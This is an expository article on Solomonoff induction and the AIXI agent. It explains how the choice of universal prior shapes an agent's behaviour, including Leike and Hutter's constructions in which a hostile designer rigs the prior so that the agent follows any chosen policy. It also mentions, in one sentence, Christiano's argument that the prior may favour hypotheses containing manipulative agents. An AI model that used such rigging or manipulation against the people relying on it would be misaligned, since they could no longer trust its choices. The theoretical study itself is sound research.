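# Universal Bayesian agents, their dependence on the prior, and the argument that the universal prior is malign

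## Bayes' law, universal priors and the agent AIXI

A universal Bayesian agent is an idealised learner and decision-maker. It starts with some probability on every hypothesis that a computer program can express, updates those probabilities as data come in, and takes the actions it expects to bring the most reward. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence of symbols using a weighted combination of all the programs that could have produced it. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter added a rule for choosing actions to Solomonoff's predictor, creating the agent AIXI.

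A learner's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it has any data. Philosophers and statisticians have long disagreed about where a prior should come from. Solomonoff's proposal offers a way around this disagreement by giving every computable hypothesis some probability, favouring simpler ones, and then updating on the evidence. Researchers dispute whether this frees a learner from arbitrary starting assumptions, especially when the learner acts as well as predicts.

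### What Bayes' law leaves open

Bayes' law is the rule that reweights each hypothesis by how well it predicted the data. Write w(ν) for the prior probability of a hypothesis ν, and ν(x) for the probability that ν gave to the data x. Once the data are in, the hypothesis has the probability

w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x)

where ξ(x) is the sum of w(ν) · ν(x) over all the hypotheses, in other words the probability that the learner as a whole gave to the data. Dividing by ξ(x) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When one compares two hypotheses the divisor cancels, and the new odds are the old odds times the ratio of the two predictions. Suppose a learner thinks A twice as probable as B, and then something happens to which A gave probability 0.3 and B gave 0.6. A and B are now level.

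Under Bayes' law, the odds between two hypotheses stay the same if both gave the data the same probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats this preservation of ratios as the essence of the rule. A hypothesis with a prior of zero also stays at zero, whatever the data.

So Bayes' law determines how beliefs change with evidence, but not what they should be at the start. In the encyclopedia's example, someone on a field trip sees a hundred ravens, all black. Whether that person should now be more confident that the next raven will be black depends on the prior. If the only hypotheses are "all ravens are black" and "the first hundred ravens on this trip are black and the others white", the hundred sightings have probability 1 under both, so they don't change the odds between them. A learner who started with odds of 99 to 1 for the second hypothesis will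 still bet at 99 to 1 that the next raven is white, without breaking any rule of probability.

Philosophers call this the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require the prior to be free from bias, which roughly means spreading belief evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. How to make this requirement precise has long been controversial. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) describes what he calls the establishment view: a prior expresses a learner's assumptions about which patterns to expect, nobody can justify such assumptions absolutely, and any set of them will suit some circumstances and fail in others. On this view there is no universal prior. Solomonoff's approach is meant to supply one, using the theory of computation.

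### Programs, universal machines and description length

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads or writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules for what to do next. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, explains how to turn each list of rules into a string of bits, sort the strings, and so number all the machines. A universal machine takes as input the number i of any machine and an input x, and does what machine i would do with x. A program is an input to a universal machine. There are infinitely many universal machines, much as there are many programming languages, and a task that takes a short program on one may take a long program on another.

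The description length of a string x, written K(x), is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs x on a given universal machine. Bédard gives the example of the first ten billion digits of π. Sending them digit by digit, at four bits each, takes 40 billion bits. A program of only a few lines can print the same digits by adding up enough terms of the series 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …). But more than three quarters of all strings of a given length have no program that is more than two bits shorter than the string itself.

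Solomonoff's weighting comes from a thought experiment in which coin tosses supply the input to a universal machine. The chance that the tosses produce a particular n-bit program is 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves a program's weight. In the first version of this idea, the total weight of the programs that print a string x was infinite. Some machine ignores its input and always prints x, so that machine's number followed by any string is a program for x. There are 2^n such strings of length n, each with a weight proportional to 2^(−n), so every length adds the same amount to the total.

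In the 1970s Leonid Levin and Gregory Chaitin repaired this by requiring programs to be self-delimiting, meaning that the machine can detect where a program ends from the program alone. No program can then be the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set, and their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. Kraft's inequality guarantees that the weights in any such set add up to at most 1, so they can serve as probabilities.

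### The Solomonoff prior

Fix a universal machine U. The Solomonoff prior gives to a string x the probability

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output on U begins with x

where |p| is the length of p in bits. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) sets out the formula in this form, along with the rule for prediction: the probability that the symbol a comes next, after x, is M(xa) / M(x). This is Bayes' law again. Programs that got the data wrong drop out, and those that remain vote on the next symbol in proportion to their weights.

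Suppose two programs, one of 10 bits and one of 13, both reproduce everything seen so far, and ignore all other programs. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of the shorter program. If the 10-bit program predicts a 1 next and the 13-bit program predicts a 0, the learner expects a 1 with probability 8/9. If a 0 comes next, the 10-bit program's weight falls to zero and the 13-bit program gets all the weight. As long as the two programs agree, however, no amount of data changes the odds. The odds come entirely from the three-bit difference in length (a 20-bit difference would give odds of about a million to one), and that difference depends on the machine. On a universal machine with different built-in instructions, the same two rules might take 13 and 10 bits, and the odds would be 1 to 8.

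*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* motivates the coin-toss picture by comparing it with one in which every possible history of the world is equally probable. In that case the past would carry no information about the future, and learning would be impossible. The coin-toss picture assumes instead that the program behind the history is random. A given short program is then far more likely to come up by chance than a given long one, so a preference for simple explanations follows and doesn't have to be added separately. This still assumes that some program produces the world, but that is a weak assumption.

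The drawback is that no computer can calculate the predictions. Sterkenburg traces the reason to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963. Given any computable predictor, a computer can generate a sequence that the predictor never learns. At each step, the computer runs the predictor, finds a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half, and writes that bit down. So no computable predictor eventually learns every computable sequence.

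Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem because it is uncomputable. A program can produce estimates that converge to its prediction, but nobody can tell how far off the current estimate is. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. Uncomputability is less of a problem for someone who only wants an ideal against which to measure real methods.

### Universal mixtures

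An agent that acts, rather than only predicts, needs hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions. Such a hypothesis is called an environment. It gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward for every history of actions, observations and rewards and every next action. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the class of all lower semicomputable environments. In these environments, a program can approximate each probability from below, but with no guarantee of how close it has come. The probabilities may also add up to less than 1, and the shortfall can be read as the chance that the environment stops. The class allows both because a program can then list all of its environments, which is impossible for the class of strictly computable ones.

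A mixture environment ξ is the weighted average of all of these environments:

ξ(percepts given actions) = the sum over all ν of w(ν) · ν(percepts given actions)

where a percept is an observation together with a reward. Weights of 2^(−K(ν)) give the interactive version of the Solomonoff prior. Feeding coin tosses to a universal machine that also receives the agent's actions gives another version, equivalent to it though not always numerically equal.

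Leike and Hutter's definition of a universal prior is much more permissive than either recipe. It allows any weights that are above zero for every environment in the class and add up to at most 1, so simpler environments need not get more weight. If we divide every weight in a universal prior by a thousand and give nearly all the freed weight to a single environment in the class, the result is still a universal prior, because every weight is still above zero. Choosing a universal machine instead of setting the weights by hand also leaves this freedom. For sequence prediction, Sterkenburg treats the choice of a universal machine and the choice of computable weights as equivalent, because both give the same family of predictors.

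### How AIXI acts

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. At step t it chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the weight of each candidate environment by the probability that environment had assigned to this observation and reward, rescales the weights as Bayes' law requires, and chooses its next action. AIXI does not treat its own actions as evidence about which environment it is in.

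The choice of action rests on a value function. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define the return from time t onwards as

R(t) = (1 − γ) · ( r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + … )

where r(t) is the reward at time t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The factor 1 − γ in front keeps the return between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 the next reward makes up 10 per cent of the total weight, the one after it 9 per cent, then 8.1 per cent, and everything beyond the first 44 steps together makes up less than 1 per cent. Leike and Hutter allow other discount schemes as well, including a finite lifetime after which no reward counts.

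A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. The value of a policy in an environment, given the history so far, is the expected return from following that policy there. Its value in the mixture ξ is the average of its values in the individual environments, weighted by their current probabilities. AIXI is a policy with the highest possible value in ξ after every history. There may be several such policies if actions tie. Because the expectation covers whole futures, it accounts for what AIXI will learn and how it will use that knowledge.

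An agent of this sort is Bayes-optimal, meaning it achieves the highest expected reward under its own prior, updated by Bayes' law. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over environments with AIXI's own weights, but that AIXI does not get the most reward in every individual environment.

An example with two levers illustrates the dependence on those weights. The left lever always pays 0.5. The right lever always pays 1 in environment A and 0 in environment B. The discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that always pulls left has a value of 0.5. An agent that tries the right lever once, then stays with whichever lever is better, has a value of 1 in A and 0.45 in B.

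| Prior probability of A | Value of left forever | Value of trying right once | Bayes-optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 0.5 | 0.56 | try right |
| 1/11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |
| 1/20 | 0.5 | 0.4775 | left forever |

The agent with a prior of 1/20 pulls left, and since A and B agree about the left lever, the reward leaves its beliefs unchanged. It therefore keeps pulling left forever, even if it is in A and could have had twice the reward. Both agents update correctly and are Bayes-optimal. They differ only in their priors, and the agent that started at 1/20 will never see the data that would correct it. A learner that only predicts avoids this problem because it sees the next symbol whatever it believes. Leike and Hutter show more generally that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of those it doesn't take.

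### An ideal that nobody can run

AIXI is uncomputable because its prior is. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) therefore treats approximations of AIXI as the subject of practical interest. Genewein and colleagues report that some algorithms come closer to AIXI as they get more computing time, but the brute-force ones need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains.

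Researchers still use AIXI as a theoretical reference point. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, place it at the far end of their scale of machine intelligence, as a limit that real systems can only approach. Other recent work changes one part of AIXI's definition and examines which results still hold. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts, so for these agents, unlike AIXI, an action is evidence about the world. Kim and Lee replace the model of the environment with direct predictions of the return, and prove that their agent comes arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour in the long run, provided its hypotheses include the true one.

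*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI from rewards to more general utility functions, calls the original "a clean and nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence". The remaining parameters are the discount scheme and the choice of universal prior. Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a badly chosen universal prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy while it remains Bayes-optimal. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that even a natural choice, the Solomonoff prior on an ordinary universal machine, may give most of its weight to hypotheses containing agents who want to manipulate whoever relies on its predictions.

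## The case that the choice of universal prior matters little

Solomonoff, Hutter and their collaborators accept that a universal prior depends on a choice of machine, but they argue that the choice makes little difference because a learner's data soon outweigh it. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) call the weighting by 2^(−K) "completely objective". They hold that Solomonoff solved the problem of inductive reasoning in much the same sense as classical logic solves that of deductive reasoning. The argument that the choice of machine matters little rests on a theorem that compares machines and on a limit to how much a universal learner can lose.

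### The invariance theorem

Take two universal machines, U and V. Since V can run every program, it can run an interpreter for U, which is a program that reads any U-program and does what U would do with it. If the interpreter takes b bits, a string with an n-bit program on U has a program of at most n + b bits on V. So

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + b for every string x

where b depends on the two machines and not on x. An interpreter in the other direction gives the same inequality with U and V swapped, perhaps with a different constant. This is the invariance theorem. In Bédard's example the two machines are the programming languages LISP and Python, and one constant limits the difference between the shortest LISP program and the shortest Python program for every string there is. The constant may be large, but it becomes negligible for long enough strings. An interpreter of 100,000 bits adds one part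 in 100,000 to a program of 10 billion bits.

The theorem holds only for machines that can imitate any other machine using a fixed number of extra bits. Bédard describes a universal machine that fails this condition because it reads its input as a row of ones, so the number 1,000,000 takes a million ones instead of 20 binary digits. No constant limits how much longer its inputs can be than those of an ordinary machine.

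For the Solomonoff prior, b extra bits multiply a program's weight by 2^(−b). There are therefore two positive constants, c and C, such that

c · M_U(x) ≤ M_V(x) ≤ C · M_U(x) for every string x

McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, use two coins to illustrate how strong this is. If one coin is fair and the other lands heads 51 per cent of the time, a run of 1,000 heads is about 400 million times more probable with the second coin, and this factor grows without limit as the run gets longer. For two universal machines, the probabilities assigned to a string differ by at most a fixed factor, however long the string is.

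### The prediction bound

The log loss of a prediction is −log2 of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. A predictor that gave the outcome probability 1/2 loses 1 bit, one that gave it 1/8 loses 3 bits, and one that gave it 1 loses nothing. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the total log loss on a sequence x is −log2 of the probability that the predictor gave to all of x.

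Let μ be the true hypothesis and w its prior weight. The mixture's probability ξ(x) is a sum with one term for each hypothesis, and one of those terms is w · μ(x). None of the other terms is negative, so

ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x)

Taking −log2 of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log2 ξ(x) ≤ −log2 μ(x) + log2(1/w)

The left side is the learner's total loss, and the first term on the right is the loss of someone who knew the truth from the start. The learner therefore loses at most log2(1/w) bits more than that person, however long the sequence. Sterkenburg presents this as a result about competing predictors, because the same inequality holds for every hypothesis in the mixture, true or false, on every sequence.

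With a prior weight of 1/1,024, the limit on total extra loss is 10 bits, or an average of 0.00001 bits per prediction over a million predictions. With weights of 2^(−K), the limit is the description length of the truth. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) derives the same limit directly from programs, showing that the Solomonoff predictor's extra loss relative to any rival machine is less than the length of the program that makes U imitate that machine.

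The bound also applies when a statistician prefers another prior. If the predictions from that prior are computable, the statistician's whole method is one of the hypotheses in the Solomonoff mixture. The Solomonoff predictor then does as well as the statistician, to within the number of bits needed to describe the method. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that this holds even when the true process is uncomputable, as with a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number.

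### From bits to mistakes

Suppose a sequence of 0s and 1s follows a fixed rule. Someone who knew the rule would lose nothing, so the learner loses at most K bits in total. If the learner always guesses the symbol it thinks more probable, then whenever it guesses wrong, it had given the actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2 and so loses at least 1 bit. It therefore makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence is.

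If the shortest program for the sequence takes 50 bits on machine U, a learner that uses U makes at most 50 mistakes. If that program takes 1,000 more bits on machine V, a learner that uses V makes at most 1,050 mistakes, however long the sequence is. Over a billion symbols, the 1,000 extra mistakes allowed are one per million symbols, while guessing by coin toss would produce about 500 million mistakes.

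A hostile designer can make the learner commit all 1,000 extra errors. Suppose the designer knows the sequence and gives V 1,000 special programs. The first is 1 bit long and gets step 1 wrong. The second is 2 bits long and gets step 1 right but step 2 wrong. The pattern continues up to the thousandth. V can also run every U-program, but only after a prefix of 1,000 bits. At step 1 the 1-bit program has a weight of 1/2, slightly more than the combined weight of all the programs that get this step right, so the learner guesses wrong. That program is then eliminated, and at step 2 the 2-bit program outweighs all the others combined. The same thing happens at each of the first 1,000 steps, so the learner gets them all wrong. After that only the U-programs are left, and the learner predicts exactly as one that uses U would.

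Solomonoff proved a similar bound in 1978 for sequences that involve chance. It limits the squared difference between the learner's probability for each symbol and the true probability, added up over all symbols and steps. The expected total is at most about K · ln 2. For a truth of 1,000 bits this is 693, so on average the learner's probabilities for 0 and 1 are off by 0.1 or more at no more than about 35,000 steps. Because the total is finite, the differences must shrink towards zero, and the learner's probabilities converge to the true ones.

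Rathmanner and Hutter also give a bound on future mistakes, which depends on how many bits it takes to describe the truth given the data already seen. Their example is a sequence that repeats one complicated picture, which takes about a million bits to describe. The bound on total errors is therefore about a million, but once the learner has seen the picture, a very short program can copy it, so few errors remain. They therefore suggest giving the learner everything science already knows before asking it anything. The learner then starts with a lot of data, and the choice of machine should hardly affect its answers.

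### What AIXI learns about its own actions

The inequality above concerns sequences that unfold whatever the learner does. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) extends it to agents by taking the view of an outside observer who knows the agent's policy. For that observer the actions are simply part of the sequence. A policy π together with an environment gives a probability to each complete history h of actions, observations and rewards, and the mixture of environments gives the weighted average of those probabilities, with the same weights as before. Therefore

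ξ(h under π) ≥ w · μ(h under π)

and the bounds for sequences carry over. Together with a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, this inequality implies that the agent's predictions converge to the truth with probability 1, for whole stretches of the future as well as for the next step.

Discounting gives later rewards less weight, so once the predicted probabilities are nearly right, a policy's predicted value must be nearly right too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves this result, called on-policy value convergence, for Bayesian mixtures and for some related learners based on data compression. AIXI therefore comes to predict correctly how much reward its own behaviour will bring, whichever universal machine defines its prior.

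*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes convergence over an unlimited future as good news for AIXI but warns that it can be slow. It also ranks the question of in what sense AIXI, or any rational agent, can be optimal at all as the most important and probably the hardest open question about optimality. Correct predictions about an agent's own policy do not settle this question, because another policy might have brought more reward.

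### Claims that hold for every machine

Another way to deal with the choice of machine is to make only claims that are true on every machine. McQueen, a philosopher, and Müller, a physicist, discuss a theory built on this principle, Algorithmic Idealism, in an "adversarial collaboration", a paper in which opponents work through their disagreement together. McQueen defends realism, the view that people live in an external physical world governed by laws. Müller defends Algorithmic Idealism, in which the basic things are "self states", patterns of information that include, for example, all of a person's experiences and memories at one moment. In the simplest version, a self state is a string of bits, and the next self state adds a 0 or a 1 with probabilities given by the Solomonoff prior, rescaled to add up to 1.

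The theory's only statistical claims are those that hold for every universal machine, provided the machine stays fixed as the string grows. The paper compares this to physicists' use of approximations that are valid when some quantity is small, although nobody defines exactly how small. Some of these claims are substantial. For example, for any computable world that takes K bits to describe, a self state has a probability of at least 2^(−K) of developing, in the long run, as if it were part of that world. The theory therefore favours simple, lawful worlds, which Müller counts as evidence for it.

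Müller also applies the theory to Boltzmann brains, brains with false memories that form by chance out of random matter. Some cosmological models contain far more of them than ordinary observers, which seems to imply that we are probably Boltzmann brains. Müller answers that a continuation of ordinary life is easier to compress than a sudden dissolution into chaos, and so is more probable however many such brains there are. McQueen objected that a Boltzmann brain's state might already contain traces of its chaotic surroundings, which would make the dissolution predictable. Müller replied that almost all such brains would be uncorrelated with their surroundings. McQueen also objected that the theory has no persisting selves for its probabilities to be about. They agreed that more work is needed on what the probabilities mean and on how people should predict when they have access to only part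 of their own state.

Neither objection concerned the choice of machine. The collaboration is therefore evidence that one can build a theory on machine-independent claims, but it did little to test whether such claims are enough. Müller acknowledges that the theory does not quite supply concrete numbers, which an agent often needs. In the example with two levers, the right choice depended on whether a probability was above or below 1/11, and two universal machines can easily assign probabilities on different sides of that threshold.

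### The size of the constant

The invariance theorem applies when two machines are fixed first and the string then grows. Sterkenburg considers the opposite order, in which the string is fixed first and the machines are chosen afterwards. The difference between the string's description lengths on the two machines can then be any size. Rathmanner and Hutter likewise concede that for any short sequence and any finite continuation of it, some universal machine predicts that continuation.

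How long a sequence must be before the choice of prior stops mattering depends on the constant, which has no upper limit. Leike and Hutter note that if the shortest program for the truth is longer in bits than the number of predictions a learner will ever make, the bound allows every prediction to be wrong. A learner that reads a million bits a second for a century sees about 3 × 10^15 bits. If its universal machine requires a prefix of 10^16 bits before any sensible program, the learner could get every one of those bits wrong without violating the bound.

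Giving the learner all of science first also helps less than it seems to. The hostile designer made V's special programs fail at the first 1,000 steps, but could just as well have picked 1,000 steps in the next century. Such programs would reproduce everything scientists have recorded so far, so the record would leave their odds against the truth unchanged, as in the example of the hundred black ravens. The learner would still make at most 1,000 extra mistakes, but the bound does not determine when.

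Averaging over all universal machines does not avoid the choice either. Young proves that such an average, with any weights that a program can approximate from below, is itself the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine, so one has to choose the weights instead of the machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone adopt one minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option that people can settle on because each expects the others to, and translate their preferred languages into it with short interpreters. The constants would then be small, and it would matter little which minimal machine people had picked. This works if people can tell which machines are minimal, but Leike and Hutter saw no answer in sight to the question of which machine is the natural one.

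The bound also assumes that the learner calculates the mixture exactly. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies predictors whose expected log loss, averaged over the prior, is within η bits of the mixture's. Their extra squared error, averaged in the same way, is at most about η, but in a single environment of weight w it can be of the order of η/w. With η = 0.001 and w = 2^(−20), η/w is about 1,000, while the bound for the exact mixture is 20 bits. The error can be this large because a predictor can be badly wrong about histories to which the mixture assigns very low probability without adding much to its average loss, and some environments are certain to produce those histories.

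Changing the machine by c bits adds a term of order c + 4^c · η to Li and Teng's upper bound on the average error. For c = 10, 4^c is already about a million. Actual errors may be much smaller than the bound, but the guarantee for approximate predictors worsens exponentially with c. Sterkenburg cites a related dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth. Solomonoff's defenders cannot answer the objection about uncomputability by pointing to approximations and also answer the objection about the choice of machine by pointing to convergence, because two approximations need not converge.

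### Actions never tried

Even a very large constant causes an exact predictor to make only a finite number of extra mistakes. The predictor observes every symbol, so a false hypothesis loses weight each time it leads to a wrong prediction.

An agent's actions determine which of its predictions are tested. The inequality behind on-policy convergence has the same policy on both sides, so it implies nothing about what would have happened under a different policy.

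Suppose the agent with two levers from the earlier example is in environment A, where the right lever gives a reward of 1 and to which the agent initially assigned a probability of 1/20. The bound allows it log2(20), or about 4.3 bits, of extra loss. The agent keeps pulling left and correctly predicts a reward of 0.5 each time, so it has no extra loss and on-policy convergence holds from the first step. If it pulled right once, it would receive a reward to which it had given a probability of 1/20, lose all 4.3 bits at once, and know from then on that it was in A. The bound limits the loss from this discovery but does not ensure that the agent ever makes it.

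An agent that started with a probability of 1/5 for A would try the right lever. The two priors differ by a factor of 4, or 2 bits of description length, and a change of machine can easily produce a difference that large. Those 2 bits raise the maximum number of mistakes from 2 to 4 for a learner that only predicts, but they reduce the reward of an agent in A from 1 to 0.5 at every step.

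## Universal priors that make an agent follow any chosen policy

In the two-lever example, changing the prior by 2 bits was enough to stop an agent from ever trying the better lever. Leike and Hutter turned such examples into general theorems by constructing two universal priors. Under the indifference prior, an agent with a limited lifetime values every policy equally. Under the dogmatic prior, AIXI keeps following whichever computable policy the prior's designer chose, unless it expects almost no reward from that policy. Both priors give every environment in the class positive weight, and under both the agent updates by Bayes' law and maximises its expected reward.

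### The indifference prior

Suppose an agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of m steps, after which rewards no longer count. We can modify a universal machine U to get a machine U′ that uses the first m bits of every program to decide which of the agent's actions to flip. If the k-th bit is 1, U′ changes the agent's k-th action from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and otherwise it leaves the action unchanged. U′ then runs the rest of the program on U with the resulting actions as input.

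U′ is still universal, because putting m zeros in front of any program for U makes it do the same thing on U′. Every environment therefore keeps at least a fraction 2^(−m) of its weight under U.

Write s for the list of swaps, p for the rest of the program, a for the agent's actions and a ⊕ s for the actions after swapping. The mixture that U′ defines is

ξ′(percepts given a) = the sum of 2^(−m−|p|) over all s and p for which U, running p on the actions a ⊕ s, outputs the percepts

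For any action sequence a the agent chooses, as s runs through all 2^m lists of swaps, a ⊕ s runs through all 2^m action sequences, each exactly once. The sum therefore has the same terms for every a, so the agent's actions don't affect the probabilities of the percepts during its lifetime. All policies therefore have the same value, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

Suppose on U the agent is certain that the left lever gives a reward of 0.2 and the right lever 0.9. On U′ a new coin toss at each step decides whether to swap the levers, so each lever has an expected reward of 0.55. If the agent pulls left and receives 0.9, it can infer that the first toss swapped the levers. But the second toss is independent of the first, so at the next step each lever again has an expected reward of 0.55.

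The same proof works for three or more actions if U′ rotates them instead of swapping them. However, it works only for the lifetime of m steps that U′ was built for. If the agent lives longer, its later actions reach the program unaltered, and the agent has reasons to prefer some of them.

### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior also works for unlimited lifetimes, and it leads the agent to follow one particular policy. Let π be any computable policy, ε a small number, and ξ the ordinary mixture of all environments. Let τ be an environment that gives each percept the same probability as ξ does as long as every action so far matches π. From the first departure onwards, τ gives a reward of 0 at every step, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell.

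The environment τ belongs to the class. A program can approximate ξ from below, and because π is computable the same program can check each action against it. The dogmatic prior combines τ with the ordinary mixture:

ξ′ = (1/2) · τ + (ε/2) · ξ

Every environment keeps at least a fraction ε/2 of its former weight, so the prior is still universal. The weights add up to less than 1, which the definition allows. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives τ a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ a weight of ε/(1 + ε).

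Let h be any history in which the agent has followed π. By construction τ(h) = ξ(h), so the data leave the odds between the two hypotheses unchanged at 1 to ε, however long h is, as with the hundred black ravens.

The agent still learns. Environments in ξ gain and lose weight as usual, and τ's predictions improve at the same rate because τ copies the predictions of the whole mixture. But the agent only gets evidence about what happens when it follows π, never about what would happen if it deviated.

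It remains to compare the actions. If the agent takes π's action and goes on following π, its expected reward under τ is the same as under ξ, and so is its expected reward under ξ′. Call this value V and suppose it is above ε. If the agent takes any other action, it gets 0 in τ, and at most 1 in the environments that make up ξ. Therefore

value of π's action ≥ V > ε

value of any other action ≤ (1/(1 + ε)) · 0 + (ε/(1 + ε)) · 1 = ε/(1 + ε) < ε

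So π's action is the only optimal one. After the agent takes it, the history still follows π, so the same comparison applies at the next step. The agent keeps following π as long as the expected value of doing so, under the ordinary mixture, is more than ε.

### A bandit with one forbidden arm

A bandit is a slot machine with several arms, each with its own pattern of rewards. Suppose arm A always pays 0.2 and arm B would always pay 0.9. Let π be the policy "always pull A" and ε be 0.01. The environment τ, in which pulling B even once means zero reward forever, then gets 100/101 of the prior, or about 0.9901. The ordinary mixture gets the remaining 1/101, or about 0.0099.

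The agent pulls A, receives 0.2, and soon expects to keep receiving 0.2. It values any departure at no more than 0.0099, about a twentieth of A's reward. Even if the ordinary mixture assigned probability 1 to B giving 0.9, pulling B would be worth only 0.9 × 0.0099, or 0.0089. The agent therefore never tries B, and after a million pulls of A it still puts the odds that B leads to hell at 100 to 1.

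Other sources of information don't help either. Suppose the agent sees a film of somebody else pulling B and getting 0.9 each time. The environment τ gives this film the same probability as ξ does, because τ copies ξ until the agent itself departs from π. The film may convince the agent that B gives high rewards to other people, but it does not change the odds that B is fatal for the agent.

One pull of B would settle whether τ is true, as one pull of the right lever would have settled the question in the earlier example. Any reward above zero would rule out τ, and from then on the agent would predict exactly as an agent with the ordinary prior does.

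The agent may abandon the chosen policy if it expects too little reward from it. Suppose that the rewards from arm A fall towards zero. Once the agent expects less than 0.01 from A, the theorem no longer guarantees that it stays with A. If the ordinary mixture by then assigns probability near 1 to B giving a reward of 0.9, the agent switches when A's expected value drops below 0.0089, because it has so little to lose by leaving A. It then receives 0.9 and is free of the dogma. The designer can postpone this by choosing a smaller ε, but no universal prior of this form can prevent it in every environment, since ε has to be above zero.

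### Imitating a policy to any degree of accuracy

Leike and Hutter show that requiring π to look worth more than ε hardly restricts the theorem, even though the condition seems to exclude policies that bring no reward. For any computable policy π and any positive margin, some universal prior makes AIXI's expected reward from the start differ from that of π by less than the margin in every environment, including uncomputable ones.

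The proof relies on discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that follows π for 44 steps gets within 0.01 of π's value whatever it does afterwards, so the designer only has to make the agent follow π for those 44 steps. There are finitely many actions and percepts, so there are finitely many histories of that length. After each of them, π's expected reward under the ordinary mixture is positive, because the mixture gives some weight to environments that would produce this history and then give reward. The designer sets ε below the smallest of these values. That value may be tiny, for instance after 44 rewards of zero in a row, and then the prior has to be more extreme.

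An agent with a finite lifetime can be made to imitate π exactly, even if π isn't computable, because only π's actions during the first m steps matter and a program can store those in a finite table. So for every policy there is a universal prior under which its actions are the only optimal ones, even if the policy is to stand still or to do the opposite of whatever earned a reward last time. The indifference prior made all policies optimal at once by producing ties. This construction needs a different prior for each policy, but it leaves no ties, so a tie-breaking rule can't change what the agent does.

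An agent with a finite lifetime can therefore behave in any way and still be Bayes-optimal for some universal prior. If it does something senseless, an observer cannot conclude that it has updated wrongly or failed to maximise expected reward.

### Prediction tasks, loops and a simulated maze

In sequence prediction, an agent that acts can do much worse than a learner that only predicts. Suppose the agent guesses the next bit of a computable sequence at each step and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. Under the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI gets a third of its guesses right, while guessing by coin toss would get half right on average.

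AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so it eventually expects, correctly, that two out of every three of its guesses will earn nothing. It still makes these guesses because it will not risk losing the value of its policy π to get one more bit right. With a discount factor of 0.9, that value is never below about 0.3, since a correct guess is at most three steps away.

Leike and Hutter note that AIXI does succeed at sequence prediction when its horizon is one step, so that it cares only about the next reward. At a step where π is about to guess wrong, the agent's expected value from following π is below ε, and the threat of losing all later rewards does not deter it from deviating. It guesses the other bit and receives a reward of 1, which refutes τ. A longer horizon usually makes an agent more willing to explore, since it has more time to use what it learns, but here it makes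 the agent more obedient to π because it has more future reward to lose.

Similar failures occur in Markov decision processes, where the next percept depends only on the current state and action. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI in any loop of states that yields some reward, or on any bandit arm that does. The result does not depend on AIXI's enormous class of hypotheses, since Leike and Hutter state it for Bayesian mixtures over reactive environments generally, provided that the designer can redistribute the weights freely.

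*AIXIjs* (2017), a set of demonstrations that run in a web browser, includes a small working example. The agent moves around a maze of 10 by 10 squares, one of which has a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step. Every step without that reward gives −1. The prior assigns a high probability, though less than 1, to the squares next to the agent's starting corner being traps that give −5 at every step forever. The maze has no traps, but the agent stays in the corner for the whole run and collects no positive reward, because waiting gives −1 a step and it expects moving to be worse.

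The agent stays put only if it strongly believes in traps. If it expected to reach the dispenser immediately after a safe move, and so to average 75 a step, it would stay put only if it thought a trap was more than 95 per cent likely. The agent in the demonstration considers a finite list of environments and plans with random simulations, so it only roughly approximates AIXI. But better planning with the same prior would lead to the same choice, so the approximation doesn't cause the failure.

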